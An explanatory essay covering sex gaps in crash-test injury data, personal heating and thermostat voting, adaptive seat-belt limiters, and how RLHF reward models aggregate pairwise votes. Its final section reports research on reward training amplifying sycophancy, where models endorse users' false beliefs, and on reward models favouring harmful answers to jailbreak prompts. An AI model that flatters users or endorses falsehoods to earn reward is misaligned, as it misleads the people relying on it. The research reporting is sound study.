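The paper's text gives the fall in women's risk between the first decade and the last as 88%, and iMagazine's *Przez dekady testy zderzeniowe faworyzowały mężczyzn* (2026) repeated that number. It appears to be a mistake, because the figures in the paper's appendix show a fall from 12.3% to 2.1%, which is 83%. The paper also gives 88% as the upper end of the confidence interval, where the estimate would not normally lie. An 83% fall is still slightly larger than the 78% fall for men.

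Jakobsson and Broberg credit a process that starts from real injuries. Engineers work out how people got hurt, set their own requirements and tests, and then check the next generation of cars against new crashes. For example, Volvo put its first side airbag in the seat rather than the door so that it would be well placed for people of more sizes and with more seat settings. In the 1990s, to reduce foot and leg injuries, it changed the pedals and the shape of the footwell and limited how far the structure pushes in. The company estimates that these changes cut the risk of moderate or worse injuries below the knee by about 60%. In frontal crashes of its 2010s models, 0.5% of men and 0.3% of women had a moderate or worse leg or foot injury, without the wide gap seen in the American data.

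This suggests that a carmaker can improve protection for women without waiting for regulators to adopt a new dummy. It is weaker evidence that Volvo now protects women and men equally. Only about 34 women and 83 men had a moderate or worse injury in the 2010s cars, and the leg figures for frontal crashes come from about two women and nine men. With so few injuries, women's true risk across all crashes could be anywhere from about 30% lower than men's to nearly 60% higher, a range that includes the gap NHTSA's researchers found.

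In frontal crashes, women's rate in the newest group was about 27% higher than men's, although this too could be chance. Volvo's rates are also unadjusted. The American gap in frontal crashes was only 20% before adjustment, though that sample included people who weren't wearing seat belts.

Only about 30% of owners currently return the questionnaire. If injured people are more likely to reply, the estimated risks will be too high for both sexes, but the comparison between men and women will be wrong only if this tendency differs between them. Jakobsson and Broberg acknowledge that data on one brand in one country are hard to generalise. The claim that Volvo is an exception would also need a comparison with other makes, which is missing. Brumbelow and Jermakian found that safer designs across the American market had helped women at least as much as men for most injuries, so some of Volvo's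 progress may reflect improvements across the industry.

### The share left for the dummies

If belts tuned to a male dummy cause part of the gap, the gap should be wider among people who wear them. Craig and colleagues' results weakly support this. In crashes other than rollovers, belted women's odds of a moderate or worse injury were 47% higher than belted men's. Among unbelted occupants, women's odds were 21% higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. The unbelted group is much smaller, so the difference between the two figures may be due to chance.

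Research on chest injuries is similarly ambiguous. Armstrong's *Comparative Analysis of Male and Female Thoracic Injury and Causation Trends* reported that the steering wheel caused chest injuries more often in men and the seat belt more often in women. Belts that press too hard on women would produce this pattern, but the women were also more likely to be wearing a belt and to be passengers, who have no steering wheel in front of them. *Comparative Analysis of Thoracic Injury and Causative Factors across Sexes* (Armstrong, Devane and colleagues, 2026) found few significant differences between men and women in where their ribs broke.

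The gap between women's and men's injury risk is widest for feet and ankles, and there the choice of dummy may matter less than what the tests measure. The American star ratings don't score ankle injuries, so carmakers earn no stars for protecting the ankles of either the male or the female dummy. Scoring these injuries would give carmakers a reason to prevent them, even before a better female dummy is available.

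A new dummy could also reduce injuries that the old ones did not cause. If women's bones break at lower forces, women would be at higher risk even in a car designed without any dummy, but an accurate female dummy would still help engineers reduce the forces on women in a crash. Evidence that the gap is partly biological is therefore not an argument against building one.

None of these researchers measured the dummies' share of the gap. Doing so would require data from thousands of crashes involving cars that differ only in the dummy used to design them. After adjusting for vehicles and crashes, women still have about 42% extra risk of a moderate or worse injury in frontal crashes, and 3 to 6% extra risk of death in recent car models. These figures are at best rough upper limits on the dummies' contribution. Differences in bone strength, belt fit and seating position account for some unknown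 part of the extra risk, as do errors in the crash data. The evidence that male dummies contribute is strongest for whiplash, where experiments have found a likely mechanism. For moderate injuries in frontal crashes, the dummies could account for anything from very little to most of the remaining extra risk.

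## Heating, cooling and seat belts that adjust to the person

A product can keep its shared default and still serve people far from the average if part of it adjusts to each person. For example, an office can have a fan or a heated chair at each desk, and a car can have seat belts that pull less hard on a light person than on a heavy one.

### Heating the person instead of the room

A personal comfort system warms or cools one person and leaves the rest of the room almost unchanged. Common types are desk fans, foot warmers, heated mats, and chairs with heating strips and small fans in the seat and back. Most warm or cool only part of the body. According to CIEE's *Small Devices, Big Impact* (2026), an account of a University of California project, cold hands or feet make the whole body feel uncomfortable in a cool room, and a warm face does the same in a warm one.

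Researchers measure a device's strength by its corrective power, which is the difference between the room temperatures that feel the same to someone with and without the device. If a person with a fan feels the same at 28 °C as they would without it at 26 °C, the fan's corrective power is 2 °C. Arachchi Appuhamilage, Rijal and Shahzad pooled 64 studies in *Localized thermal control for global impact* and found an average corrective power of about 2 °C and a maximum of 8 °C. They calculated these figures from people's votes by assuming that one point on the seven-point scale always equals 3 °C, so the figures in degrees are less certain than the votes.

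Two degrees would cover the 1.4 °C difference between people at 1.0 and 1.2 met. The devices also improved the average vote by about one point. In the normal-curve model used earlier for PPD, a device that could move anyone's vote by up to one point in either direction would cut the share of people dissatisfied in a neutral room from 5% to about 0.1%. In a room one point too cool, the share would fall from 26% to about 3%.

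Results in real offices are less consistent. The best result comes from a field study of heated and cooled chairs. By the end, its 40 participants reported 96% thermal acceptability, well above the 80% that comfort standards aim for, according to ASHRAE's *Personal Comfort Systems Study Collects Data to Better Predict Occupant Thermal Comfort*. In another trial, described in *Analysis of the Thermal Comfort and Energy Performance of a Thermal Chair*, the number of satisfied people rose from 19 of 44 (43%) to 34 of 44 (77%), just short of the target. The users set their chairs anywhere from 29 to 45 °C, which suggests that one fixed temperature would have helped far fewer of them.

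A German trial of personal heating devices found no clear benefit to overall comfort. In the winter of 2022–23, Germany limited public offices to 19 °C to save gas. *Local personalized heating in a field study* (Warthmann, Syndicus and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that winter in which seven university employees each had a heated chair and two heating panels, one on the desk and one under it. Eight colleagues had no devices, but most of them shared an office with someone who did. Over three weeks, about 60% of the votes from people with devices were neutral, compared with 75% from people without. The devices warmed hands and legs, but not feet.

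This was a weak test of the devices. The rooms were often warmer than 19 °C, so there was little discomfort to relieve. The group without devices was also seven-eighths male, while the group with them had four women and three men. Only the people with devices answered the first and last surveys of the day, when votes were furthest from neutral.

Most of the other evidence comes from laboratories. Only 17% of the studies pooled by Arachchi Appuhamilage and colleagues took place in ordinary buildings, and half had 16 participants or fewer. In *Personalized Environmental Control Systems (PECS)*, a review of 324 papers, Khovalyg, Bivolarova and colleagues (2025) warned that journals may have favoured positive results. *Energy and Indoor Environmental Quality Performance of Personalised Environmental Control Systems*, from the International Energy Agency's buildings programme (IEA EBC), notes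 a lack of long-term studies in real buildings, which matter because people may get used to a device and notice its benefit less.

### When the devices save energy

A heated chair saves energy only if someone also turns down the heating. Arachchi Appuhamilage and colleagues suggest relaxing room temperature settings by 2 to 3 °C and estimate that this could save 20 to 30% of a building's energy.

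In the German trial, Warthmann and colleagues assumed that heating used about 5.5 kWh a day per office worker and that lowering the room temperature by 1 °C saved 10% of that, or 0.55 kWh. At typical settings, the three devices together drew 100 watts, or 0.8 kWh over eight hours, so the room has to be about 1.5 °C cooler before they save any energy. The chair alone drew only 12 watts, which a reduction of about 0.2 °C would offset. These figures treat a unit of electricity as equal to a unit of heat, although electricity usually costs more.

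Energy use therefore depends heavily on the choice of device. In tests reported by Zinzi (2026), desk devices in near-real offices saved 10% of cooling energy but used 3% more energy for heating, because the desk fan heater was inefficient. An ordinary space heater is far worse, drawing 1,000 to 1,500 watts, according to CIEE. That is as much as 50 to 75 of the 20-watt hand and wrist warmers CIEE researchers are developing. When staff bring space heaters into an overcooled office, the building uses energy for cooling and heating at once.

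Kim, a researcher at the University of Waterloo who has studied the chairs in the field, argues that savings require tight coordination between personal devices and the central system. The California project is building a desktop hub to connect the two. As of April 2026, its researchers had not yet tested the devices in real buildings.

### Learning one person's preferences

A building could also adjust the temperature automatically, using a personal comfort model for each occupant. The model predicts how that person would rate their comfort, based on sensor readings and their past ratings.

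*Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on 72 office workers. For four weeks, a smartwatch prompted them seven times a day to report whether they would prefer to be cooler, warmer or unchanged. A ring recorded their heart rate, and sensors at home and at work measured temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide. For each person, the researchers trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the air is above 24 °C, and is fitted to a different random sample of that person's answers.

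They also reanalysed older data from 20 people in Singapore, using air temperature, humidity, temperature near the body, heart rate and clothing as inputs. The table gives the result for the median person. The balanced score runs from 0 to 1 and weights the three possible answers equally, however rarely the person chose each one.

| Method, Singapore data | Votes predicted correctly | Balanced score |
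|---|---|---|
| Personal comfort model | 74% | 0.51 |
| Always the person's most common answer | 70% | 0.33 |
| Random guesses in the person's usual proportions | 61% | 0.39 |
| One model for everybody | 52% | 0.28 |
| PMV | 51% | 0.33 |

Other researchers have reported similar advantages over PMV. *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) puts the improvement in accuracy at more than 30 to 50%, and *Learning Personalized Thermal Preferences via Bayesian Active Learning with Unimodality Constraints* (2019) cites 70% accuracy against 56% for PMV on the same data. The Singapore results fit that pattern, since going from 51% to 74% is a relative improvement of about 45%. But always guessing each person's usual answer, without using the sensors, would achieve 19 of those 23 percentage points. In the newer data, the personal models were right 78% of the time,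 compared with 75% for always guessing the most common answer.

One person in Singapore voted for "no change" 225 times out of 231. That person's model was 97% accurate but missed all six requests for a different temperature, the only votes a thermostat could have acted on. This failure shows up in the balanced score, and the personal models still beat every alternative on that measure, so they do learn something. Their margin is modest, at 0.41 against 0.31 for PMV in the newer data. The balanced score is also flawed, because a person who never gives one of the answers can lower a model's score regardless of what it predicts.

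A common estimate is that a model needs about 60 votes per person. Hirsch and colleagues trace it to a study that averaged the number of votes at which each person's model first stopped getting more accurate, although some of those models later started improving again. In their own data, accuracy had not settled even for the people with the most votes. They instead suggest collecting at least ten examples of the rarest answer for every input, a rule of thumb from statistics. With six inputs, that means 60 votes for the rarest answer, but the 72 office workers averaged about seven in 110 votes. At that rate, a person would have to vote roughly 970 times, which would take more than four months at seven votes a day. Some statisticians think the rule is too simple, but 60 votes in total still seems too few for anyone who is usually comfortable.

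Researchers have tried two ways to collect less data from each person. One is to group people by personality, sex or past votes and use the group's data to predict a new person's preferences. Hirsch and colleagues found that these cohort models did no better than simple guesses. When the groups were based on questionnaires, putting people in the wrong group often made no difference to the predictions or improved them.

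The other approach is to ask only when an answer would be informative. In *Enhancing personalised thermal comfort models with Active Learning for improved HVAC controls*, Tekler, Lei and colleagues (2023) trained several models on different parts of the data and asked for a vote only where the models disagreed most. This matched the accuracy of a model trained on every vote, with 31% fewer votes.

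### Several people, one thermostat

Even perfect personal models don't determine what temperature to choose when several people share a room. Tekler and colleagues find the temperature range in which each person is likely to want no change, then identify the temperatures that fall within the most people's ranges. They choose the highest of these, which saves cooling energy in Singapore.

In the earlier example, 70% of an office wanted 20 °C and 30% wanted 26 °C. If everyone tolerates a two-degree difference, this rule gives 22 °C. The majority is still satisfied, and the minority is four degrees too cold instead of six. But using the same rule to save energy on heating in winter would give 18 °C, the lowest acceptable temperature, and leave the minority eight degrees too cold. The choice of tie-break can therefore matter more to the minority than the accuracy of anyone's personal model.

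Tekler and colleagues ran a computer simulation using preferences collected from 58 people. The learned profiles predicted that more than 98% of occupants would be comfortable, but nobody sat in the resulting rooms and rated their comfort.

*Humans-in-the-Building* (2024) proposes a different rule. Each user sends a signal of +1 when too cold and -1 when too hot, and the system looks for a temperature at which the signals add up to zero. This prevents a single complaint from dominating, but the signals also add up to zero when two people are too cold and two are too hot.

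The trade-off between the majority's comfort and equal treatment also appears in tests. Ma (2023) found that majority rule gave the best individual comfort overall, while rules designed for fairness, or a mix of the two, gave the most equal comfort. *Exploring fairness in participatory thermal comfort control in smart buildings* warns that the majority, the mean and the median can all be unfair to some occupants, and uses a definition of fairness from scheduling, the study of how to share a limited resource over time.

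Voting also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Under the mean rule, the example office is set to 21.8 °C, but if everyone in the minority claimed to want 30 °C, the mean would rise to 23 °C. Using the median avoids this problem, because someone who already wants a temperature above the median cannot raise it by naming a higher one. In this office, however, the median is 20 °C, which is what the majority wants.

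*Evaluation of Thermal Control Based on Spatial Thermal Comfort* (2025) tested three ways of combining occupants' PMVs into one setting for a real room. On average, none left more than 70% of people exactly neutral, but all three kept over 86% within one point of neutral. They meet an 80% target only if people who feel slightly cool count as satisfied, and Mayer's results on dissatisfaction give reason to doubt that they do.

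Much of the problem is social. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (2026) notes that household rules determine who may change the thermostat and how much the family will spend. Parkinson and colleagues cite research in which women compromised more than men in disputes over temperature and had worse outcomes, and in which the comfort gap between the sexes widened as more people shared a thermostat. A desk fan avoids some of this negotiation. In Parkinson and colleagues' survey, a third of dissatisfied men complained of too little air movement and a third of dissatisfied women complained of too much.

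### A seat belt that gives way

In a frontal crash, the seat belt has to stop a person who is still moving at the car's original speed. A stiff belt presses very hard on the chest. A load limiter caps that force. In a typical design, a metal bar inside the belt reel starts to twist when the pull reaches a set level, letting out more belt so the person slows down over a longer distance.

The right cap depends on the person's mass. If the force is constant, the energy it has to absorb is

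force × (distance the car crumples + distance the person moves forward) = ½ · mass · speed²

Suppose a car going 56 km/h slows at a steady rate to a stop while its front crumples by 60 cm. Suppose also that the shoulder belt has to stop half of the person's mass and that there are 30 cm of free space in front of the chest. If we ignore the airbag, a mid-sized man needs the belt force capped at 5.2 kilonewtons (kN), roughly the weight of 530 kg. The table applies that cap to people the size of the three standard dummies.

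| Occupant | Forward movement with a 5.2 kN cap | Cap that would use all 30 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Small woman, 49 kg | none | 3.3 kN |
| Mid-sized man, 78 kg | 30 cm | 5.2 kN |
| Large man, 101 kg | 57 cm | 6.8 kN |

The small woman is too light to trigger the limiter, so the belt pulls on her with 4.9 kN, about 50% more than necessary. The large man runs out of space and hits the steering wheel or relies on the airbag. If the small woman sits closer to the wheel and has only 20 cm of space, her ideal cap rises to 3.7 kN. A cap of 3.3 kN would be enough for the mid-sized man in a 40 km/h crash in which the car crumples by 43 cm. So a good limiter needs to account for mass, seat position and the severity of the crash.

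A two-stage limiter has a high and a low force level, and sensors determine which one it uses or when it switches between them. Jakobsson and Broberg report that around 2008 Volvo introduced one in its rear seats that responds to the occupant's weight and the severity of the crash. Multi-stage limiters have more levels. The belt in Volvo's new EX60 also responds to body size, posture and seating position, according to Carscoops' *Car Crashes Are 60% More Dangerous For Women*.

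The benefit of adaptive belts in real crashes is harder to establish. Carscoops writes that the EX60 belt could "potentially" reduce injuries to smaller people, which is the purpose of the design, not a measured result. Jakobsson and Broberg found that belted rear passengers in Volvos were about as well protected as people in the front, but they didn't separate the limiter's contribution from that of belt tensioners, side airbags and stronger structures. TU Graz, which doesn't sell cars, recommends adaptive limiters based on its crash reconstructions, but its summary gives no estimate of how many injuries they would prevent.

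Older people probably have the most to gain from a gentler belt. Under the American chest-injury formula, compressing the mid-sized male dummy's chest by 26 mm is as dangerous at age 65 as compressing it by 42 mm is at 35. Yet none of these descriptions lists age among the limiter's inputs. A fit 30-year-old and a frail 80-year-old of the same build register the same weight on a seat sensor, so a car would have to get the occupant's age from the occupant or estimate it some other way.

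### People who adjust nothing

A heated chair needs very little information about its user, because the user operates it and can correct a bad setting within minutes. A seat belt's force has to be set in a fraction of a second, and most people never find out whether the setting would have been right, so sensor errors are much more serious in cars. In the simple model above, a large man misclassified as a small woman would need about 126 cm to stop, while a small woman misclassified as a large man would be no worse off than with the fixed 5.2 kN cap. The fixed cap for a mid-sized man is therefore a safer fallback than the gentlest setting when the sensors disagree.

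A more common problem with comfort devices is that people don't use them. In the German trial, the devices were off until someone switched them on. In more than 40% of answers to the first survey of the day, people said they would prefer slightly warmer conditions, often with the devices still off. The heated panel on the desk got in the way of tasks such as marking exams. The chair had two heat levels, and some people found one too weak and the other too hot, so they turned it off. Arachchi Appuhamilage and colleagues list confusing controls, high cost and poor integration with existing heating among the wider obstacles.

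Automatic control could help people who never touch the controls. Warthmann and colleagues cite an experiment with heating panels in a mock-up of a train, in which automatic settings kept people as comfortable as personal control did, provided the settings were right for each person. Meeting that condition raises the earlier problem of learning a person's preferences from a few votes. A simpler improvement is to turn a chair's heating on low when someone sits down in a cool room, and off when they leave.

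A belt limiter that automatically sets the right force can't make up for a belt in the wrong place. TU Graz warns that a thick winter jacket or a blanket can let the body slide under the lap belt.

Carmakers also have little reason to fit adaptive belts unless safety tests reward them, which TU Graz recommends. Volvo added its rear limiter without that incentive, but other carmakers may not have done the same. Jakobsson and Broberg cite an American analysis in which adults under 50 were as safe in the back as in the front in cars from 1990 to 1996, but more likely to be seriously injured in the back in cars from 1997 to 2007. The American researchers suggested that safety had improved less in the back than in the front, where most of the testing took place.

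The tests would also need more body sizes. If a programme uses only a mid-sized male dummy and a small female one, a carmaker can earn full marks with one belt setting for each, without anyone checking how the belt performs for a woman of average height who weighs as much as the male dummy.

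## How pairwise votes become a reward model

Fanger's volunteers rated how warm they felt, but developers of AI assistants usually only ask people which of two answers to the same request is better. Most people find this easier than writing a good answer or explaining what makes one good, but the choice doesn't record how much the difference mattered to them, so someone who slightly prefers a shorter answer counts as much as someone who badly needs the information in the longer one.

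### From choices to scores

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes its standard form. Developers start with a language model already trained on examples of good answers. The model writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and people choose one answer from each pair. Developers then pool the choices. Each record contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but normally nothing about who made the choice.

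The next step is to fit a reward model, which gives each answer *a* a score, r(a). It is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. To connect scores with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(-(r(a) - r(b))))

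Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these chances, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

A computer adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, it minimises this loss:

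loss = average of log(1 + e^(-(r(chosen) - r(rejected))))

The loss for one choice is 0.13 if the chosen answer is two points ahead, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen answer is two points behind. Confident mistakes therefore produce a large loss. If people split 60-40 over a pair, the average loss is lowest when the more popular answer leads by 0.41 points, the lead at which the formula predicts a 60-40 split.

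Finally, developers train the language model to write answers that score highly. They maximise

average score - β · (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the trained model's probabilities for different answers move away from the original model's. β sets how heavily training penalises that movement. Without a penalty, the model could drift towards answers unlike any that people had compared, for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

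### Hidden context and the Borda count

The Bradley-Terry formula treats everyone as if they shared one set of scores and their votes differed only by chance. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what happens when that is false. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is not given to the reward model, such as who the person is.

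The paper's example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. They vote against answers that mention it, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. Answers get slightly better for most customers, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

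Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with hidden context, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count. In elections that use this voting rule, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below them on each ballot. For a reward model, an answer's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

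Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the lowest possible loss, a tiny change to any one answer's score makes no difference to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero shows that each answer must then satisfy

average over alternatives b of 1 / (1 + e^(-(r(a) - r(b)))) = Borda count of a

The left side is the share of comparisons the reward model predicts the answer will win, and the right side is the share the answer actually wins. If comparing an answer with itself counts as a tie, the left side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda count therefore has a higher score.

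The equation predates AI. Halpern and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose work Bradley and Terry later rediscovered. Halpern and colleagues' theorem describes an ideal case, with unlimited votes and a reward model that can give each answer whatever score fits best.

Hidden context can also be the question a rater was asked. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a public dataset in which raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The pooled records don't show which question a rater was answering. The researchers then tested reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an AI model into doing something harmful. A reward model trained on the pooled votes scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness votes. But the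 model trained on harmlessness votes was no better than chance at predicting which answer people found more helpful.

They also trained a version that predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one variant, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness votes and 77% for the harmlessness votes, but only 53% when the two sets of votes were pooled. A developer could therefore detect that something was missing from the data without knowing what it was.

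### A worked example with financial aid

Suppose the college chatbot can omit financial aid (X), mention it briefly (Z) or explain it fully (Y). The table below gives invented values for how useful each answer is to the 80% of users who don't need aid and the 20% who do. It also gives each answer's Borda count and fitted score under two assumptions about how people choose.

| | Omit (X) | Mention briefly (Z) | Explain fully (Y) |
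|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the 80% | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| Value to the 20% | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Average value | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Borda count if people always pick their favourite | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Fitted score in that case | 0.97 | 0 | -0.97 |
| Borda count if choices follow Bradley-Terry | 49.7% | 52.5% | 47.8% |
| Fitted score in that case | -0.01 | 0.07 | -0.06 |

A brief mention has the highest average value because the majority loses almost nothing and the minority gets more than half of what they need.

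However, if people always pick their favourite of a pair, omitting aid wins. The majority choose X over Z every time, even though they gain only 0.05, and the minority's loss of 0.6 doesn't appear in the votes.

If each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with the values in the table as scores, the brief mention wins. The majority hardly care whether the chatbot mentions aid, so they choose X over Z only 51% of the time. The minority care more and choose Z over X 65% of the time. In the pooled votes, Z beats X by 52% to 48%. People's inconsistency is useful because it reveals how strong their preferences are. The fitted scores are also close to the average values, once those are shifted to have a mean of zero, because the Bradley-Terry curve is almost straight for small differences.

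That depends on how inconsistent people are. If all the values were ten times larger and choices still followed the formula, people would be more consistent and X would win again, with a Borda count of 63.0% against 62.2% for Z, even though Z would still have the highest average value. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives another case in which changing only the amount of noise in people's choices reverses the ranking of two answers.

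### When the scores match average value

Siththaranjan and colleagues identified a condition under which the fitted scores always rank answers by average value. An answer's value to one person is its average value plus a personal deviation. These deviations must be independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution for every answer. A further technical requirement is that two answers' deviations can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, which is true of deviations that follow a bell curve.

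This describes careless raters well, because if everyone wants the same thing but misjudges each answer by a random amount, the errors cancel out and the best answer gets the highest score. It is a poor description of groups with different needs. In the financial-aid example, knowing that someone needs aid tells you how far all three of their values are from the average. The deviations also differ in size, because the two groups are 1.0 apart on X but 0.3 apart on Y.

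No algorithm can fix this using the same votes. Suppose the chatbot can only omit aid or explain it fully, and people always vote for the answer they value more. Omitting it wins 80-20 and also has the higher average value, 0.80 against 0.76. Now suppose the full explanation is worth 0.9 to the majority instead of 0.7. Its average value rises to 0.92, making it the better answer, but it still loses 80-20. Since the votes are identical in both situations, any method that relies only on them must choose the worse answer in one of them.

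Shirali and colleagues proved a similar result for people whose choices are noisy, provided the votes are anonymous and there are at least two types of user. So noise helps in some cases but does not solve the general problem.

Numerical ratings would avoid this difficulty. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted by least squares to the values people assign to answers recovers the average value of each answer, even when there is hidden context. But a given rating would have to mean the same thing for everyone. Fanger's comfort votes at least recorded how strongly people felt, which pairwise choices do not.

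### When Borda overrules a majority

The Borda count doesn't always favour the majority. If 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A, then B wins the count even though most people prefer A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

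Answer B wins, even though 60% of people prefer A to B. If C is removed, A wins by 60 to 40. So whether A or B wins depends on C, even though nobody prefers C to B.

Choosing B is defensible because everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 40% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring answers that are broadly acceptable over answers with stronger but narrower support. But B could have a lower average value than A. If the values of A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0 for the larger group and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 for the smaller, A averages 0.64 and B only 0.42. The fitted scores would then rank B first, even though A has both majority support and the highest average value.

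C's influence is harder to defend. In training, C is an answer the language model happened to write, and it could be a clumsier wording of B. Halpern and colleagues report that standard reward learning is sensitive to such near-copies, which are common because language models often write the same answer in several ways. If A and B are equally common among the answers people compare, B wins once C makes up more than a fifth of those answers.

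Sometimes a much smaller change can reverse a ranking. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising one answer's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two answers ranks higher. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because the ranking depends on these shares even with unlimited data.

The Borda count can also favour answers that few people strongly prefer. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups rating summaries. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. The medium summary has the lowest average value but the highest Borda count.

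They found a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was only the second or third choice of each political group. Averaging estimated preferences put "not at all likely" first instead. The researchers had to infer how strongly each group felt from how often it chose each option, so the example illustrates how the two rules differ but provides little evidence about how AI models behave.

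Borda also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, as averaging did with the thermostat. If the 60% who prefer A pretended to like C better than B, B's Borda count would fall from 70% to 40%, and A would win with 60%. A paid rater who sees a few scattered pairs has little reason or opportunity to do this, but an organised group of users voting on a product might have both.

Real reward models don't follow the theorem exactly. The same internal settings produce all the scores, so a model can't score each answer independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model that adds up weighted features of an answer can score one answer below another even when every voter prefers the first. This happens when the settings that best fit the other comparisons get the unanimous one wrong. The proof doesn't show how common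 this failure is.

Developers also change the rule when they prepare the data. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems take a majority vote on each pair and discard the size of the majority. A 60-40 split then counts the same as a unanimous vote, and an answer's rank depends on how many head-to-head contests it wins. Under that rule, A beats B in the example above whether or not C is included.

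### How training sharpens the result

So far, a 60-40 vote has produced only a modest difference in scores. Training the language model on those scores can turn that difference into near-certainty. The model that best balances high scores against the penalty for changing has

probability of an answer ∝ starting probability · e^(r/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". For a 60-40 vote, the difference in scores is log(60/40), or 0.41. Dividing by a β of 0.1 gives 4.05, and e^4.05 is about 58. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, the majority's choice becomes 58 times as likely as the other, which is a split of about 98-2.

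Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the trained model would give the majority's answer if the two answers again started out equally likely.

| Vote | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51-49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60-40 | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
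| 80-20 | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

With β at 1, the model would give each answer as often as people prefer it. But the large penalty would also keep the model close to its starting point in every other respect, so it would learn less from the votes. Slocum and colleagues argue that the problem arises because a single number controls both how varied the answers are and how closely the model sticks to its earlier training.

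The effect on the financial-aid example depends on how people choose. If a model starts out equally likely to give any of the three answers and is trained with β at 0.1, it omits aid more than 99.9% of the time when people always pick their favourite. When their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, it mentions aid briefly 56% of the time, omits it 27% of the time and explains it fully 16% of the time. At a β of 0.01, even that small lead makes the model mention aid briefly almost every time.

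The result also depends on the original model's probabilities. If that model gave the minority's answer 99% of the time, a 60-40 vote against it at β = 0.1 would raise the majority's answer from 1% to only 37%. Real training only approximates the ideal result, but a loss of variety still appears in practice. When Slocum and colleagues asked a model trained on preference votes for short stories about a doctor and a relative, it frequently reused the same doctor's name and family relationship.

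Developers often want sharpening. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should be able to recognise a misconception that half of people believe, but should not repeat it in half of its answers on the subject. Slocum and colleagues put disagreement between raters at 37% in the dataset they used, and say that much of it is probably random error. If so, following the majority removes mistakes. Neither argument applies to the college chatbot, where the minority understood the question and need a different answer.

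Sharpening also magnifies small biases shared by most raters. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that training makes answers endorsing a user's false belief more common when they are over-represented among the answers the reward model scores highly. Suppose a model endorses false beliefs 20% of the time, and raters choose the endorsement over a correction in 52.5% of comparisons. With β at 0.1, training would raise the rate to about 40%. If the rate started at 0.1%, it would rise to about 0.3%, a much smaller change in absolute terms.

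In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models commonly favoured agreement on some prompts, and that this preference predicted which way the language model's behaviour would shift. OpenAI attributed the flattery in a ChatGPT update to putting too much weight on short-term feedback, an explanation Shapira and colleagues consider consistent with this mechanism.

A harmless case shows how far a small bias in a reward signal can spread. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the growing use of words like "goblin" and "gremlin" by the company's models partly to a reward signal that favoured them. The words became less common in one model after OpenAI retired a "Nerdy" personality. But they became more common again in GPT-5.5, which never had that personality and had started training before the company found the cause.

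Developers can also use a reward model without retraining the language model, by generating several answers and showing the user only the one with the highest score. The size of its lead doesn't affect the choice. If the language model is equally likely to give either of two answers and one scores even slightly higher, the best of six attempts will be that answer 98% of the time, whether the vote was 60-40 or 51-49.

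### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. They started from the formula for the ideal trained model and rearranged it to express an answer's score in terms of probabilities:

r(a) = β · log(trained probability of a / starting probability of a) + a constant for the prompt

The constant is the same for every answer to the prompt, so subtracting one score from another cancels it. Developers can then put the remaining term into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of r and train the language model directly on people's choices. Each step makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, with the largest changes where the model ranks the rejected answer above the chosen one.

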